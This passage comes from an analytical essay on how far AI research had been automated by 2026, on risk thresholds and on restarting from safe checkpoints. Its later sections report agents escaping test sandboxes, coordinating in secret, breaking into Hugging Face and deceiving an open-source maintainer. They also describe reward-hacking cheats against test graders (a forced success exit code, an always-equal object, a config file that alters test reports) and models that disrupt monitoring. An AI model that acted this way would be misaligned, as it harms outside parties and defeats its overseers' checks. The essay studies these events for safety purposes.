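Later systems changed more than the harness. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SELFWRITE, a system in which a language model writes changes to its own weights. The model first answers 500 mathematics problems. It can then compare the activity inside one of its layers on the problems it got right and wrong, and write a program that weakens the pattern associated with wrong answers. Eight separate sessions each produce a candidate change. The software tests the candidates on hidden problems and keeps the best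 one if it beats the current model. The changed model then writes the next round of changes.

After five rounds, accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems had risen from 76.3 to 77.75 per cent, or about seven more problems solved. On the problems used for selection, the successive gains were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points, with no sign of acceleration. The software stores every accepted change separately, so people can undo it without retraining the model. But the mathematics tests don't measure a change's other effects on the model's behaviour.

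Other systems automate post-training. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports results from PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents train small models for particular tasks. In April 2026, the best agents' models scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions trained by human experts. In June, Clune's new company, Recursive, published *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), which announced records in training language models on a fixed budget, training small models quickly and writing fast kernels.

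The agents carry out a training plan better than they reconsider it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analysed 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench. Agents completed the process, repaired failures and improved the models, but did not switch strategies without a person redirecting them. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly makes up for this weakness because its selection rule regularly returns the search to an earlier version in its archive. *AutoTrainess* (2026) similarly found that even powerful agents struggled to manage training, and got strong results by building human researchers' methods into the harness.

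By October 2026, agents could do much of this work well. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten leading models each post-trained the same Nvidia base model, and all ten produced working assistants. The best assistant, made by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's own assistant across 12 tests of ability.

In a second stage, the agents used feedback from people to improve their assistants. Eight of the ten assistants received higher style-adjusted human ratings, but one assistant became more likely to comply with harmful requests. All the agents had started from the same checkpoint, Nvidia's base model, which was still available for another attempt. However, someone had to test for harmful compliance to know that a restart was needed.

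## How much AI research Anthropic and OpenAI had automated by late 2026

AlphaEvolve and the systems that followed it worked on problems that people had set. An AI that could improve AI without a fixed limit would also have to choose its problems and notice when an approach had failed. In June and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research their models were doing. At both companies, AI agents wrote code and ran experiments on a large scale, but people still decided what was worth doing.

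### Code and experiments at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because the company's records miss some of Claude's contributions, and the rest includes code that ordinary software generates automatically.

The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have left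 the errors unfixed, so the fixes didn't save anyone four years of work.

People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so Claude now also checks proposed changes. When Anthropic tested Claude as a reviewer on past changes, Claude found about a third of the bugs that had caused failures of the claude.ai website. Because human engineers had written that code, the trial gives little indication of how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

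Anthropic also tests each new model on a small research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These results are comparable because everyone starts from the same code, but that code leaves a lot of room for improvement. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent when it worked on code that experts had already tuned.

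In another project, Claude agents designed the experiments themselves, to study whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the weak model got 60 per cent of test questions right and the strong one could get 80, closing 23 per cent of the gap would bring the strong model to about 65 per cent, and closing 97 per cent would bring it to about 79.

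People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could test one idea after another and get a score for each. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells, which is some evidence that small experiments can't replace large ones.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested the research judgement of various Claude models on records of real work from early 2026. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed the models only what had happened up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It rated the model's step better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

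The researcher had made a mistake at every one of these moments, which gave the models an advantage. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been a strong one, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a share x of all decisions were wrong turns, a model with these scores would suggest the better step in this share of cases:

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x)

This is more than half only if x is above 0.68, so the model would have better judgement overall only if the researcher went wrong at more than two-thirds of decisions. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell which of its suggestions to follow.

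Anthropic argues that AI research may need less of this judgement than people think. Major new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if people still set the research directions, each could direct far more work than before.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

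By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for about 25 hours for every eight hours of human work, or 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Until June, the agents had run for fewer hours than the people worked. This ratio counts all the time agents spend running, whether or not their work is useful. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, which may explain part of the increase.

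The agents still needed a lot of help. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Because agents also failed at some tasks of this length, they completed less than half of all such tasks alone. For example, if agents succeeded at 70 per cent of these tasks and needed help with 55 per cent of the successes, they would complete about 32 per cent alone.

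OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by kind of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share. Counting words exaggerates the gap between planning and other work, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for an experiment may take a thousand lines. But OpenAI also says that people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system.

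### Two papers that the reviewers rejected

Most of these measurements come from the companies themselves and concern tasks with clear goals. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a fixed score. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables is receiving data that no longer resembles what it was built for.

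An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 worth of access to the model, computing power for experiments and an open internet connection. It couldn't find the original authors' answers online. Those authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

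The agents did all the engineering, including surveying the literature, repairing crashing servers and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' first hypotheses, but the agents abandoned theirs after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model that didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would work.

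The agents could also send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing direction, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Agents in the PostTrainBench study also struggled to change strategy without a person to redirect them.

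Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. When the evidence went against an attractive claim, the agents dropped it, although their papers would probably have been better if they had tested the claim properly first.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them. However, the tests took place in mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat them with newer models. They don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, agents that can't write a good conference paper might still automate most of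 the work that improves models.

### How much faster the models were improving

The rate at which a company's models improve is a more direct measure of the improvement loop. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

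The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

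A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If AI tools doubled the speed of research once and then brought no further gain, progress would continue at twice the old rate without accelerating. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What researchers and forecasters expected

In August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of these fifteen expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Kirgis and colleagues later found the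 same difference in their tests, which they call shadow evaluations.

The interviewees disagreed about how far the process would go. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear view of the path ahead expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. But 16 of the 25 interviewees expressed some scepticism that each improvement would lead to further ones.

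Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Interviewees suggested that people who believe in this path are more likely to join the companies, where they then see rapid progress firsthand. They also pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. The sample wasn't random, so it can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through recommendations and personal connections.

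Field's conclusion favours Drexler's order. He expects AI to improve faster at AI research than at other work, partly because developers can automatically check whether code runs, and partly because the companies are aiming for this. Nobody can check a plan for seizing power that way. But writing good code is only part of AI research, and choosing a laboratory's research direction is also hard to score.

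The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress than most of the interviewees did. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter. But by November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had previously expected it soonest, giving it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

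METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. Simple extensions of the trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model, restricted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These dates are not independent, since several rely on METR's figure. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.4 than to 2, much of the reason for the shorter forecast disappears.

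Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In that case, less than a year might separate an automated AI researcher from a system with the strategic and persuasive abilities a dangerous agent would need. Such a system wouldn't necessarily have long-range goals of its own. But Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to give even the automated researcher the goals those companies intend, so they expect people to start the loop of AI improving AI with a system they can't trust. Drexler's plan relies on that first system being trustworthy.

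### What would count as crossing the threshold

Drexler gave no test for recognising an AI capable of rapid, open-ended improvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, and a model reaches the "High" level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then strengthen its security. The research intern OpenAI announced in September sounds close to this description.

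The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would reach it either by developing a superhuman research-scientist agent or by making a gain as large as the one between its earlier models o1 and o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. It must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is well below five times, even allowing for the different baselines. The test of pace would also give a late warning, because after three months at five times the 2024 speed, a company would have made 15 months of progress at the old rate. The other test could work earlier, but the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define a superhuman research scientist. AI already surpasses people at some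 narrow research tasks. The essay also points out that OpenAI used outside evaluators for other dangers when it released GPT-5.5, but not for self-improvement.

OpenAI's framework doesn't help much in determining which of Drexler's two thresholds comes first. OpenAI used to put self-improvement and autonomous action in one category, but separated them in 2025. It now sets levels for self-improvement, but none for a model's ability to carry out long plans without human direction, or to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown, because OpenAI thought it didn't yet understand well enough how those abilities could cause harm. OpenAI could therefore announce that it had built a recursive improver without having an agreed test for whether a dangerous agent had come first.

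Anthropic gave a lower figure in its public risk report of August 2026, which said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version expressed less certainty and called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

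The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the measurement's uncertainty. One of Field's interviewees had pointed out a year earlier that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it follows the danger people care about.

Crossing the threshold may also commit Anthropic to less than it once would have. The company rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and lists version 3.3 as taking effect that May. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the rewrite, describes a move away from "hard commitments", although Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

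### Proposed safeguards, and the missing rule about checkpoints

Another set of thresholds came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets the first threshold at the point where AI agents automate most of a company's internal research. By the paper's definition, a company has reached it when giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

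Giving up AI would reduce a company's output more than laying off half its staff if AI actually makes each person more than twice as productive. With a fourfold gain, for example, giving up AI would leave a quarter of the output, while the layoffs would leave about half. Anthropic's research staff put their own gain at about fourfold in March 2026, so the company may have been past the twofold threshold even if they overestimated it.

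Before a company gets there, Clymer and colleagues recommend that its staff thoroughly understand how its systems are trained and tested, even when AI does the work. Staff should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. AI agents reach the second threshold when they can improve themselves or other systems to a catastrophic level within about a year, with little human help and limited computing power. By then, companies should be ready to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks, and to stop anyone, including the AI itself, from stealing the software. These recommendations don't bind any company, and Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

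The recommendations include a plan for restricting suspicious agents and, if necessary, shutting them down, but they don't include keeping a harmless checkpoint or restarting from one. OpenAI's rule for the Critical level also omits both steps. It requires the company to stop development but doesn't specify where to restart. OpenAI partially paused training in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, not after finding that it had reached the Critical level.

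The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the relevant danger threshold or had the required safeguards. This rule limited which models Anthropic could keep, but didn't require it to keep a harmless one for a restart. A binding duty to restart would also fit poorly with the more flexible policy that replaced that version.

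Developers save checkpoints anyway, so a suitable one may well exist when they need it. A rule would be more useful for deciding when to go back, how far to go, and who has the authority to abandon the newer model. Clymer and colleagues' first recommendation would help developers decide how far to go back, because staff who understood each stage of training would have a better idea of which checkpoint was saved before the problem began.

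## The July 2026 incidents: harmful agent behaviour before full automation

In July 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations during two sets of security tests. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a public software project while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still chose the research directions and decided which models to build, so the harm came before AI could build its own successors. Whether this counts against Drexler's order depends on the kind of harm.

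### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous work and left out the instructions and automatic reviews that keep its commercial agents within bounds. It relied on an isolated test environment with no direct internet access.

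The agents escaped on 8 July, according to OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code and some other private data. They also misused accounts at other companies. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking, made worse by some tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work.

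Training had encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the software it was given had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the whole machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that such behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

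Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, but the reviewers found that most had a slightly different motive, which was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

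Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. As far as the reviewers know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective", and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the reviewers, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Their deception mostly targeted the scorer. The reviewers had about 1,300 agent records, far too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The review did not cover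 the earlier training, so the only account of how the behaviour arose comes from OpenAI.

When OpenAI restored the missing safeguards (its commercial instructions and agent software) in preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its former level. This is less reassuring for anyone planning to restart from a checkpoint of the model than it is for customers, because instructions don't change the weights.

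### Claude Mythos 5 and the software project

In its test, UK AISI asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because models with alignment training had not seemed to need that instruction.

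UK AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who decides which changes to accept. The volunteer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

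One agent also left information in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used it. Every run of Mythos 5 used the same weights and started afresh, which is the routine reset that Drexler recommends between tasks. The reset failed to keep the runs separate because information stored outside the system carried over from one run to another.

UK AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agent's persistence and partly to AISI's own mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the task. But the agent also attacked in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic was harsher about its own model, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

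In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in a simulated copy to find out whether the model had believed that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

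A mistaken belief therefore explains little of the behaviour. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would hold in situations they believed were real.

### Limited harm came first

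Neither company could yet build a successor without people, so limited agent harm came before recursive improvement. This doesn't refute Drexler's assumption that recursive improvement comes before strong agent risk. The July incidents are consistent with either one coming next.

The incidents count against some of the reasons for expecting Drexler's order. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Long research projects need both qualities, and both made the attack worse. If this is typical, developers who try to build an AI that can do research will also make its misbehaviour more serious.

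The incidents are mixed evidence for Drexler's services model. Drexler had warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and the message board is an example. Each agent had a limited task that ended when it submitted an answer, but together they ran a campaign for several days and divided the work among themselves. Drexler also expected competition for efficiency to keep services focused on their tasks, but OpenAI had removed that pressure by giving some of its agents far larger allowances for reasoning than its customers can buy. Since agents with more time to work were more likely to join in, Drexler's advice to limit a service's time and resources looks sound.

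### Whether strong agent risk is only more of the same

One could argue that the two levels of danger differ only in degree, because the agents already matched much of Drexler's description. They had broad knowledge, made plans that lasted for days, recruited others and found effective means. An agent like this, given a two-year task such as running a business, would need long-term plans, resources and continued operation to finish it. It would then act much like an agent with long-range goals of its own, and the difference might not matter to the people it harmed.

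The behaviour also appeared in unrelated tasks. During training, OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions to copy a software library, find missing files and change the time on a post. This is some evidence of a lasting aim, possibly to get a high score.

The case for a difference in kind is that this aim ends with each task. An agent trying to pass today's test has no reason to plan for next year. Making it more capable gives it better ways to pass the test, but doesn't by itself give it goals for the wider world. An agent with long-range goals would also have had good reason to stay quiet during a test and wait, but these agents discussed their deceptions openly in their written reasoning, and their heavy activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services, which brought in the security staff. In UK AISI's test, no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's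 own systems.

Strong agent risk requires both goals and means. The evidence so far favours the second case on goals, because the agents in July lacked the necessary ones, and the first case on means, because they could already break into a well-defended company. If training later produced an agent with lasting goals, it might not need much more ability to become dangerous, so developers could have little warning.

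### How old a safe checkpoint would have to be

OpenAI's dates show how long a problem can exist before a company acts on it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first known activity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | First known unexpected activity by agents | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team sees signs of the behaviour | 36 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test, but they let it continue | 68 |
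| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down | 76 |
| 8 July | Agents get out by another route | 79 |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 82 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 90 |

The delay was much longer than early reports suggested, because the behaviour behind the break-in began long before the break-in itself. The Decoder wrote that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible, which is about right if counted from the break-in.

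In early July, OpenAI repaired the test environment but did not change the model. It rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents running on the research model found another way out and set up a new message board. OpenAI had trained that model while the earlier message board and internet access were available. It thinks this training reinforced the habit of improvising such channels, which probably made the agents more likely to think of it during the test.

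OpenAI doesn't say how far back it would have to go to find a safe checkpoint. The following estimate is an inference from its dates. Any copy saved after 20 April might already have had the tendency, so on 19 July the developers would have needed one at least 90 days old. If they had kept one copy a month, the newest suitable one could have been almost 120 days old. In general,

age needed = detection lag + time the tendency took to show + up to one interval between saved copies

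If the tendency had taken a month to show, the answer would rise to between 120 and 150 days.

Ninety days may be too cautious, because the first sign was a single file that an agent wrote where nobody expected one, which may have meant very little. Counting from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet, gives 54 days. But there is also reason to go back further than April, because OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which it had rewarded agents for cooperating through an approved tool. A checkpoint from after that training might look harmless in every test and still produce the same behaviour later.

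People caused most of the delay. If OpenAI had stopped on 26 May, when its staff saw the signs, a checkpoint 36 days old would have been enough under the same assumptions. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI has since connected its monitoring to staff on call day and night, and calculates that the new system would have alerted them more than a day before the break-in. That might have prevented the break-in, but it would have reduced the age of the checkpoint by only about ten days, unless the system had also caught the activity in April or May.

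Other incidents in 2026 took days to months to detect. UK AISI noticed Mythos 5's attacks three days after they began. Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August, after a first search had missed it. In that test, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. A checkpoint from before that incident would have been at least six months old by then.

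A 90-day lag would be much more serious once AI was doing the research. Suppose again that strong agent risk appears three doublings of software efficiency after that point, and that the first doubling takes one month. At r = 2, the risk appears after 2.2 months, when a problem that began on the first day would still be undetected. At r = 0.7, it appears after 4.2 months, leaving developers about five weeks after detection to stop, choose a checkpoint and start again.

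Developers who restart from an early checkpoint would also have to find every copy of the model they were abandoning. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all known work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, and two days later it stopped training the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more checkpoint from the same family still in use. Locking away a model's weights doesn't remove what its agents have left in other systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained control of an internal service by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

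### Why monitoring is getting weaker

That September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguished two kinds of alignment in *An Alien Mind*. An AI has goal alignment if it tries to accomplish the goal it is given, and value alignment if it acts on good principles even when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run, but thinks both of the main ways to train it have weaknesses.

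One way to train a model to behave well is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. OpenAI's agents, for example, kept to a rule against manipulating people while they broke into Hugging Face. The other way is to include good examples in the early training data for the model to generalise from. If developers then train the model hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to reinterpret its good-sounding principles to permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks that recent incidents with another company's model were probably an example, and the invalid excuses that Mythos 5 gave in UK AISI's replays fit this pattern. This matters for restarting from an early checkpoint, because a model that has good values at that point could lose them in the new training.

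Developers therefore need to watch what training does to a model. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company rewards the result and avoids rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable for three reasons:

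1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so the pressure to look good can reach the reasoning too.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

He hopes that better training methods, and monitors that can also examine a network's internal activity, will make up for some of this. He also says that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, he expects confidence in monitoring to limit progress more and more, and he doubts that any company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. He says this even though his company is trying to build an automated AI researcher. He strongly expects that current progress could continue into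 recursive self-improvement, and he wants people to remain part of that process.

Weaker monitoring would also make it harder to choose a checkpoint. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training and found that cheating had increased over that time. If future models write down less of their reasoning, or write it to please a reader, developers may be unable to tell when a problem began. They would then have to restart from a much older checkpoint, or test what later training does to each candidate checkpoint.

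## Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments: one starting model, several training paths

Redevelopment can only work if the same early model turns out well or badly depending on how developers train it next. The nearest published test of this is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), where MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks and then checked whether it behaved badly elsewhere. Other researchers have since compared preventing such cheating, permitting it, and trying to train away its effects.

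### How the model learned to cheat

The experiment started from a pretrained model. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, who rebuilt it at UK AISI, it then went through four steps:

1. The researchers teach the model that certain ways of cheating exist. In one version they train it on invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that describe the cheats. In the other they describe the cheats in the prompt.
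2. A short round of training on past coding sessions prepares the model for the next step.
3. The model goes through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. The grader runs a set of tests on each program, and the cheats fool it.
4. Once the model cheats regularly, the researchers test its behaviour in situations that have nothing to do with those tasks.

The first of the three cheats ends the program before any test can fail, using the exit code that signals success. The second returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the correct answer succeeds. The third adds a settings file that changes how the testing software reports its results.

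The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in the unrelated tests, which included chances to disrupt a monitoring system and to frame a colleague. Training on the documents alone had not made them behave worse, so in Anthropic's models the misbehavior came from being rewarded for cheating.

This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect earlier in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

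In Anthropic's experiments, a checkpoint that looked harmless led to a model that behaved badly after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model had already learned the cheats but did no worse than usual on the tests of behaviour.

### The same experiment on public models

Anthropic's training tasks and Claude's weights are private, so Golechha and colleagues used public models and a public set of programming problems. They generated about 70,000 documents describing the cheats. After training on these documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without any hint in the prompt. The table shows how often each model then misbehaved, with an average over the whole set of tests.

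| Model and run | Average | Disrupts monitoring | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Both runs of each model started from the same weights and used the same tasks, differing only in the random numbers used in training. The smaller model framed its colleague in 65 per cent of tests after one run and 39 per cent after the other. If chance alone can make that much difference, one good result from a new training path doesn't show that the path is safe.

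The link between cheating and wider harm was also less consistent than in Anthropic's experiments. Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, never learned to cheat from the documents. When Golechha and colleagues described the cheats in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most settings, but most of the added misbehaviour appeared in two of the tests. When they combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model became less misaligned. In two of the four models, the documents alone made behaviour worse before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen.

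Golechha and colleagues also found runs in which the model reasoned in writing towards an honest solution but submitted code that cheated. This happened more often when training penalised the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour. Developers who restart from a harmless checkpoint might want such a penalty to keep the new model close to the old one. The comparison rests on only a few runs, but it suggests that the penalty could make cheating harder to see without stopping it.

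### Preventing the cheating, or permitting it

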